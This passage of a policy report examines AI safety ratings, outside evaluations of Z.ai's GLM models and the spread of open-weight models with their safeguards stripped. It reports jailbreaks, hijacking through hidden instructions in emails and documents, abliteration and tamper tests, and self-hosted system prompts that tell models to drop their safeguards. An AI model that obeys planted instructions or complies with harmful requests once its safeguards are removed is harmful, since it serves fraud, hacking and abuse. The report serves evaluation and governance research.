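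Between the publication of the Future of Life Institute's index and October 7, Arena added new models from all nine graded companies. Whether the grades are now obsolete depends on how quickly the companies change their habits. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Anthropic's score moved from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01, although all three had released several models in between. But xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47. Some of the movement may come from two new indicators and a new reviewer rather than changes in the companies' conduct.

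It seems reasonable to trust a six-month-old grade on something like whistleblower protection more than one on model testing, because a company can replace its flagship model several times between editions. The Winter 2025 edition remained the latest until July 7, when its newest evidence was almost eight months old.

### Image, video and voice generators

More frequent editions of the AI Safety Index would still miss developers whose models do not compete as chatbots. Arena's separate rankings for models that make or edit images and video include models from Ideogram, Krea, Recraft and Reve, none of which the index grades. The index does grade some companies that make image generators, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, but it includes them because of their language models.

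As a result, the ratings treat the same harm unequally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked xAI down because Grok generated sexual images of people, including minors. A company that made only an image generator could allow the same abuse and not be graded. The transparency index scores one such company, Midjourney, but on disclosure.

Adding these developers to the AI Safety Index would take some redesign. The indicators on watermarking, incident response and whistleblowing would apply to an image company with little change. The safety benchmarks mostly would not apply, because researchers built them for language models. A good score for refusing dangerous written requests is weak evidence of whether a program will refuse to make a fake nude from someone's photograph.

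Voice generators are even harder to select. Arena's log from late April to late October 2026 covers rankings for text, code, search, documents, images and video, but none for voice. Someone listing companies whose software can imitate a particular person's voice would have to find them another way.

### Biological tools

AI-enabled biological tools are the least like the models in the chatbot rankings. Researchers train them on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and scientists use them to design proteins, develop vaccines and predict how a virus might mutate. The same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

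A language model can refuse a request because the request usually reveals something about its purpose. A biological tool may take in a sequence and return another sequence or a number, which gives a refusal mechanism or text filter very little information about the user's purpose. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that existing approaches to governing AI, which emphasize content filters and refusals, do not fit these tools. RAND Europe, the research institute where Zakaria works, built the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

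The Global Risk Index assesses the tools themselves. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the literature, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. They judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, and they chose 57 for detailed assessment to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They gave each of the 57 a composite score based on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

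RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", the level at which it recommends action, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a closer look case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) were open source.

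Almost a quarter of the assessed tools were therefore Red, but that share doesn't apply to biological tools in general, because the researchers picked the 57 from among the most advanced. The thirteen Red tools make up about 1% of all the tools they found, and it's unknown how many of the 1,074 tools they didn't assess would have scored Red. A Red score is a judgment of how much a tool offers someone who wants to misuse it. It doesn't estimate how likely misuse is, and making a pathogen still requires laboratory skill, materials and time.

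The index also shows why the usual ways of finding important AI developers would miss these tools. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24, and Zakaria says many need only modest computing power and openly available data. Some proposed and existing rules for AI apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, because this is thought to predict what a chatbot can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers it an open question whether the same is true in biology. A small university group could make a Red tool with far less computing power than these rules cover, and without appearing on a leaderboard.

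Grades for the large companies are still partly relevant to this risk. Biological tools are often difficult for non-specialists to use, and a general AI agent could make them easier by planning the work and running the software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body set up by leading AI companies, focuses particularly on this combination and leaves aside many tools for harmless classification or quality control. A graded company's tests and filters are one barrier to misuse when its agent does the planning, but they don't stop someone from connecting a biological tool to an open-weight agent on a private server.

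Unlike the company ratings, the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it assessed (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). This is understandable, because a public list of the thirteen worst tools would also help people find them. But without names, the index cannot put public pressure on particular developers, and outsiders cannot check the scores.

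A list of the most advanced tools also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is developing an observatory that would search for new tools automatically, screen their technical descriptions with a specialised language model and refer the most worrying tools to experts. It would publish summaries and share the details with trusted government users. Developers would also get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools, but RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

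## What does a developer's grade say about its open-weight models?

Z.ai is a useful test case because it has both a grade and a leading open-weight model that outsiders have tested. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It received a D- in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the grade doesn't reflect that model. Still, if grades are to help people judge risk, a company's grade should give some idea of how its next model will behave.

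### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) released its findings on July 17, ten days after the index came out. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking.

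To make these comparisons, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of many tests into one number per model, using a method developed for human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and does a separate calculation for hacking.

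A single number doesn't show how a model's performance varies between tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI doesn't publish PortBench, so developers cannot easily train their models on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of its own software tests. Such discrepancies are a good reason to have outside tests as well as companies' own reports.

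The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing exploits over as many as 300 messages, probably because the tasks involve dangerous work without mentioning a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

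GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried worked on it. CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

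SaferAI, the nonprofit that scores companies' safety policies, also tested the model and got a worse result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

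The Next Web doesn't report the number or wording of the tasks, so the two evaluations are hard to compare closely. The hacking results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled exploit writing more than openly malicious requests. The biology results are harder to reconcile, because GLM-5.2 refused at least some of CAISI's questions. SaferAI may have asked for different things or judged refusals differently.

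CAISI's comparison also favours the American models in one respect. It tested them with the filters that the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without adding any. This fairly compares what a user could get from a closed model and a self-hosted one, but is less fair as a comparison of how well the developers trained their models to refuse. It also does not cover Z.ai's own hosted service, which may block more. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, but people who self-host the model can remove them, so CAISI regards its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

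More refusals are not always better, either. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A test that counts every refusal as a success would penalise GLM-5.2 for helping the victim of an attack. People can also bypass closed models' refusals. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

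### Where the grade and the tests agree

Z.ai's F for risk assessment, the domain that covers testing for dangerous abilities, fits CAISI's findings. CAISI looked for Z.ai's own figures on GLM-5.2 and found none for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, one of the reviewers' main complaints about the company.

The most informative evidence in the index, however, is the benchmark results for GLM 5.1, the model before GLM-5.2. One benchmark, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 requests that violate typical company policies or government rules. GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 out of 1 for refusing them appropriately, the highest of the eight models scored. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.86.

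Another benchmark uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. GLM 5.1 scored 98.4 on it and Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. These scores appear to be the percentage of questions each model did not refuse. The Future of Life Institute describes them as refusal rates, but it averages them with five other scores for which lower is better, and the published averages only make sense if the numbers are non-refusal rates.

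GLM 5.1 was the best of the eight at refusing plain violations, but it answered nearly every hazardous virology question. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2's response to hacking requests. GLM 5.1 also resisted attacks on AI agents better than DeepSeek's and Mistral's models, scoring 75.8 while each of the others scored about 91 (lower is better). This is consistent with CAISI's hijacking results. Anyone who read these tables in July would have had a decent idea of how GLM-5.2 would behave.

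The letter grades do not show any of this. Z.ai's C- for current harms combines the benchmarks with the domain's other indicators. A model that refuses crude requests and helps with expert ones could get the same C- as a model that does the reverse. The first model is probably more worrying for severe harms, because a capable attacker is unlikely to announce a malicious purpose.

The grade also leaves out how capable the model is. Z.ai might well have received the same D- for following the same practices with a much weaker model, which would have been far less useful to a hacker. And the grade barely reflects who can get the weights. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have almost identical overall scores and the same C- for current harms, even though anyone can download Z.ai's flagship model and Alibaba keeps its own closed.

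### The delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

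Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with very few conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

A later rating could reasonably credit Z.ai for this. The company published hacking scores, which it had not done for GLM-5.2, and let outsiders examine the model while it could still change its mind. The delay also gave defenders a chance to use the model before attackers could. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and fixing such flaws before a release leaves fewer for attackers to use.

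But two weeks is short, since organisations often take much longer to install fixes. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it expected to release the weights whatever the tests found. Axios mentions no result that would have stopped the release, which is the most important missing detail for a rating. If a company says in advance which findings would make it keep a model closed, outsiders can check whether it keeps that commitment, which they can't do if it only announces a waiting period.

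In November, Z.ai and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI published a risk management framework that addresses this gap in principle. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can fully release green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues cite the handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

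How much credit the document deserves is debatable, because it mostly sets out what developers in general should do, and ratings of company policies give more credit for firm promises about what a company will do. It also deliberately leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. It would therefore do little to raise Z.ai's F in existential safety.

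If the reviewers nevertheless raised Z.ai from a D- to a C for safety frameworks, its overall score would rise by about 0.2, enough for a D. But the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded would be as dangerous as before. Released weights stay the same unless someone else alters them, even if the developer's conduct and grade change.

### How the index treats published weights

The index deals with open weights most directly in its indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, one of nine indicators under current harms. According to the indicator's definition, publishing a model's full weights could let users disable every protection, unless the company has built in safeguards that resist tampering.

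The table summarises the evidence the reviewers received.

| Company | Flagship model considered | Flagship weights public? | Other weights released | Evidence notes a lack of tamper-resistant safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | No | None listed | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | No | gpt-oss | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Gemma | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark | No | Llama | Yes |
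| xAI | Grok 4.2 | No | Grok 1 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | No | Smaller Qwen models | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Yes | – | Yes |

An open-weight developer could do well on this indicator by making its safeguards hard to remove, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods. For now, publishing a flagship model's weights more or less guarantees a poor result. The indicator's definition doesn't mention filtering hazardous material out of the training data, although this is one of the more durable protections available to an open-weight developer.

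The evidence is also somewhat uneven. It includes the lack of tamper-resistant safeguards for the older or smaller models that Meta, xAI and Alibaba have released, but has no similar remark about OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. The Institute assumes that the public has no access if a company says nothing publicly about fine-tuning or releasing weights. This is sensible for closed models, since a company can't release weights to the public in secret. But it favors a company that lets selected customers fine-tune its models without announcing it.

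### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the index and objected to the method. In a statement to Axios, it said that businesses that use its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

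The fine-tuning indicator cannot explain much of Mistral's result. If reviewers gave the nine current harms indicators equal weight, raising Mistral's grade on this one from an F to an A would add 4/(9 × 6), or about 0.07, to its overall score of 0.33. Mistral would still be last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. Mistral also got an F for governance, which includes whistleblower protection, and a company can protect whistleblowers whether or not it publishes weights.

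Mistral also missed a chance to supply evidence by answering the Institute's survey. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, says it contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response. Z.ai, which also publishes its flagship weights, did respond.

The objection has more force against the benchmarks. They test a model without the controls that a business might add, so they could underrate a model meant as a component for other companies' products. But other open-weight models did much better on the same tests, so a developer can release an open-weight model that refuses more than Mistral's does. On AIR-Bench, Mistral's model scored 0.40, compared with 0.78 for DeepSeek's and 0.94 for Z.ai's.

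Mistral is also right that open weights allow a kind of scrutiny that the index hardly rewards. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without needing access to Z.ai's. A company gets no credit under any of the ten information sharing indicators for publishing its weights, even though this is the most thorough disclosure of a model's behaviour that it could make.

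The reply to Mistral's first argument is that a customer's controls protect only the people who use the model through that customer. A bank's filters, however good, have no effect on a fraudster who downloads the same model file. Developers' own controls have the same limit, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out and Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3. The developer alone decides what the file contains and when to publish it, and it cannot undo the release.

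This is a good reason to expect more care before the release, though it does not make the developer responsible for everything that strangers later do with the model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes to see what a determined attacker could achieve, and that they treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.ai helped write these recommendations, so closed competitors are not the only ones arguing for a stricter standard.

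### One scale for both kinds of developer

The three companies that publish their flagship weights average 0.56 in the index, and the six that don't average 1.63. The gap could reflect bias against open models, but the groups also differ in other ways. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been working on this the longest. The groups' scores also overlap, since Z.ai, which publishes its flagship weights, scored higher than Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which keep their flagships closed.

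Much of the index seems fair to both kinds of developer, since either can test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, explains how the developer of one open-weight model reached its risk decisions. It rates the model's chemical weapons risk as "Limited" because the model's knowledge of chemistry is comparable to that of other open-weight models and adds nothing to the scale or accessibility of harm. This is a marginal risk argument, and a reviewer could object that small increases add up, but the report does give reviewers reasoning they can assess.

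Some controls are available to only one kind of developer, so a scale that gives points for monitoring and account bans will always favour closed models, while one that gives points for private use and outside inspection will favour open ones. It would be fairer to grade developers on whether they chose a form of release that suited the danger they had measured. A developer could then get full marks for publishing the weights of a fairly harmless model, and a closed developer could fail for putting a dangerous model behind weak filters. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach to release decisions, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

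Some open-weight developers would still find this unfair. If a model is very good at hacking and no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, its developer might be unable to get a high mark without keeping the weights private. That would be harsh if the grade were meant to measure effort, because the developer might have done everything technically possible to make the release safe. But the grade would accurately reflect how much risk the company chose to impose on others, since it could have decided not to publish the weights. The benefits of open models might justify that risk, but readers can weigh the two more easily if the grade doesn't combine them.

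Companies that publish both closed and open-weight models are harder to grade, and they make up most of the index. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud all have closed flagships and have released the weights of other models. The benchmarks cover only the flagships, and there were no results for Meta. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview had the highest average of any model on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1. That score doesn't measure the safety of the Qwen models that people can download, which Alibaba can no longer monitor or withdraw.

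The Institute could fix this by testing each company's strongest downloadable model alongside its flagship and reporting the results separately. Anthropic would have no second result, and Z.ai's two results would be the same. Meta's second result would be for Llama 4, which is no longer its leading model but which anyone with a copy can keep using.

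## What happens to open-weight models after release?

Meta's leading model is now closed, but people still publish new versions of its older Llama models, often modified to refuse less. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 4,386 Llama variants of this kind on Hugging Face in September 2025. The AI Safety Index grades Meta but generally not the people who made these variants.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit Far.ai defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026). Most of the models in the study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, though the university calls them leading models. Five of the 21 had extra protection against tampering. Early tests on models with 32 billion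 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, but these are still much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that a more capable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests once its safeguards were gone. The article is a Taiwanese summary of an investigation by the news site Transformer.

### From one release to many copies

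One person usually weakens a model's safeguards, and another repackages the altered model by compressing it into a format that runs on ordinary computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks both steps on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. One account published 192 originals, from which other people made roughly 1,800 copies.

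At least 1,055 accounts published original altered models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 uploads, but 10a Labs says that further copies of them still exist.

Few people who modify open-weight models need to ask the original developer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow anyone to change and republish a model, make up more than 60% of the licences that uploaders report. The creator of one popular tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times).

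Most modified models are still based on releases from companies that the AI Safety Index grades. By 10a Labs' percentages, roughly three quarters come from model families released by Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral. The Index gives these companies overall grades from a C for Google DeepMind to an F for Mistral, but those grades don't cover changes other people made to the models.

Blaming a developer simply for having many modified copies of its models would be unfair. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new derivatives of all kinds in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Most derivatives have nothing to do with removing safeguards. 10a Labs thinks people modify Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and a better-safeguarded model could attract just as many modifications if it were equally popular.

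### How many there are, and how often people download them

Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop refusing requests, in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News. That month, the developer of one tool for making them told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

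Other counts use different definitions.

| Source | Date of count | What it counts on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models matching a broad list of search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Originals with weakened safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Repackaged copies of such models | 8,164 |
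| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| 何 | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The numbers don't form a single trend. Sokhansanj included terms such as "roleplay", which people also use for models with their safeguards intact. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort 17,727 search results, and the model classified 30% of them as irrelevant, so a simple keyword count may be much too high. But nobody checked the AI's sorting by hand, and both studies could miss modified models that their uploaders didn't label as such.

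10a Labs found only about 1,500 originals from the four and a half months after the tool came out, and the tool accounted for around half of them. The figure of 3,500 models may therefore include repackaged copies, or production may have risen sharply in the spring. Either way, the number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before the tool existed to about 338 afterwards.

Modified models are still a small part of the hub. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026. The modified models that 10a Labs identified, counting originals, copies and blends of several models, make up about 0.5% of these. Many are also fairly weak, since 41% are based on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops.

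Hugging Face does not publish how many people are behind a download count, so the number of users behind the thirteen million downloads is unknown. A rented server that fetches the same model every time it starts can add to the total every day. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the modified models in the study, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from twenty accounts made up 86% of the modified-model downloads, so models from most of the other accounts probably had few users.

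Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. One person can download a model and give thousands of others access to it, or pass the file on through another site. Hugging Face had no download figures for almost a tenth of the models in Sokhansanj's study. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected their data, so it leaves out any that the hub had already removed, even if people were still using them.

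A download count also doesn't measure what people do with the model afterward. They may delete it, use it to write a novel or use it to plan a fraud.

### What people use them for

There are good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse requests. Security researchers may need one to study attacks, and police may use one to simulate a terrorist plot, as experts told WXXI News. Other users are annoyed that chatbots turn down harmless requests. The tool's creator also objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what an AI model may talk about. According to 何, he says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an obvious interest in saying so, and no one has measured the share.

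Evidence of harmful use is also mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help making scam calls. Neither case shows how common such use is or whether the model gave accurate information.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied 80% of the time on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. But compliance doesn't always mean useful help, because a small model might give instructions that don't work.

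Software built on these models is somewhat better evidence of what people want them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model with weakened safeguards. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware.

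They called the other 75% ambiguous, so even a program that summarises documents did not count as harmless. The 25% is also a share of published projects, many of which may have hardly any users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the jump in the number of modified models. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a free program that lets people easily download and run models from a catalogue. Availability in a convenient catalogue seems to matter more for use than the number of modified models. The people who run such catalogues are therefore important, but a rating of developers would not normally look at them.

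Experts disagree about whether the benefits of unrestricted models justify the risk. In 何's account, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the dangers, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. The AI researcher Andy Arditi would like researchers to be able to adapt a model without removing all its safeguards.

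### Safeguards lost by accident

A company can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests but left their general abilities largely intact. A firm might train a model on its customer service records and never notice the weaker safeguards, because the model would still do its job well.

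Harmless fine-tuning has a smaller effect than deliberate tampering. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, one small Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. These results come from the settings that did the most damage, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably do less.

But the number of models affected could be much larger. The counts of modified models rely mainly on labels such as "uncensored", so they mostly miss models whose developers don't know that the safeguards are weaker. Many companies also never publish the models they fine-tune. Most models with weakened safeguards may well be missing from every count, even if the deliberately altered ones are more dangerous.

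A good grade for the original developer might make this problem worse if a customer took it as a reason to skip further testing. Repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning is sensible, but the original developer cannot do this for customers it doesn't know about. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open-weight model can also remain in many products that depend on that model.

### Self-hosted models that outsiders could see

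Researchers usually can't see self-hosted models, but some owners leave their machines open to the internet. Ollama, a program for running models, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but an owner can change a setting to let other machines connect. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days looking for computers running Ollama that anyone could reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the main report on the project, counts 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

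Many of these computers were online only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them just once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. According to SentinelLABS, thousands of separate owners decide how to run the models, but nearly all of them depend on what a few companies chose to release.

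According to a January 2026 Reuters story carried by Newsmax, the researchers could see the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed. A system prompt is a model's standing instructions for how it should behave. The researchers judged that 7.5% of the prompts they could see could enable harmful activity, which is equivalent to a little under 2% of all the models observed.

The 2% figure doesn't show how many self-hosted models are dangerous, because the researchers don't know what the hidden prompts said, and a prompt that could enable harm doesn't prove that anyone caused any. Someone with a modified model may also not need a suspicious prompt, because the model already complies. SentinelLABS gives a narrower figure, a lower bound of 201 computers with standard prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards.

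The scan also missed every machine that its owner had closed to outsiders, as both careful criminals and careful hospitals would do. The open machines are therefore a poor sample of self-hosting as a whole, and it is hard to say whether they make self-hosting look more or less dangerous than it is.

A stranger could use an open machine to write spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the machines were set up so that the model could use other software, which could let an intruder do more than generate text. SentinelLABS presents these as threats and does not measure how often they happen. If they do happen, it would be hard to judge the harm from the developer's grade or the owner's intentions.

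### Who still has control

Once a developer has published a model, hubs, hosting firms and application makers have more practical control over it than the developer does. The most important hub is Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Under its rules, users must reduce the risk that anything they upload could be used to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, and they must do so before uploading it. Hugging Face also bans models meant for breaking into systems or generating malicious code. It can remove content and suspend accounts (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*).

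Enforcement is patchy. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down the cyberattack model, a version of GLM-5.3, but its uploader's other models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 version advertised as refusing fewer than one in ten harmful requests. 何 also mentions versions of a DeepSeek model that remained available although their uploaders offered them for cyberattacks. Uploaders' silence about a model's purpose therefore doesn't fully explain why some models stay up.

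The record on sexual images is similar. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user had more than a dozen add-ons on the site for making fake nudes of political figures. The add-ons broke Hugging Face's rules against nonconsensual sexual content. The company had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations but left many others up, which suggests that it relies heavily on outsiders to find them.

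Hugging Face also runs applications on its own servers, where it could screen outputs as well as uploads. The nonprofit AI Forensics asked nine of the most popular image-editing applications there to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did. It found that only 3% of the applications it audited had any checks on what they produced, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face replied that the researchers' methods produced many false positives and gave a distorted picture of the site (Ubiratã Online's *Hugging Face sob fogo cruzado*). That objection might apply to the 3% figure, but it seems less likely to explain the seven undressed images.

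Some of Hugging Face's safety measures protect the people who download models. For example, the company works with a security firm that scans uploaded models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These scans don't stop someone from downloading a model and using it to harm others.

Stricter rules at one hub can move models to another. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users organised to save the files and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The ban still made the models harder to find on Civitai, and it shows that payment companies also have some influence.

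A hub could affect more copies by acting against the few accounts that do most of the repackaging than by removing originals one at a time. But this would also affect legitimate work. One of the three largest repackagers had published more than 26,000 models, only 6% of which had weakened safeguards.

Hosting firms seem more selective than hubs. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on many companies' servers. Some firms do sell access to uncensored models, though. 10a Labs describes one that paid for a version of a Mistral model that refuses very few requests, and now sells access to it. Other people then repackaged that version 73 times.

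Developers keep some responsibility after release. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers cannot be held responsible for every misuse but should anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them. A company rating can assess whether they have done so. It would need other evidence to assess whether a hub removes dangerous uploads promptly, a host checks its customers, or an application maker tests a model after fine-tuning it.

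None of the developer ratings covers how companies moderate the code and models they host, even for companies it grades on other things. SaferAI has scored Microsoft's written policy for managing the risks of its own models. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which allows source code that people could use to develop malware on the grounds that it has educational value, and the score doesn't cover that decision. Nvidia also has a SaferAI score, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer. How well Nvidia moderates those models would not affect its score under SaferAI's current criteria.

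## How often can a harmful output be traced to its source?

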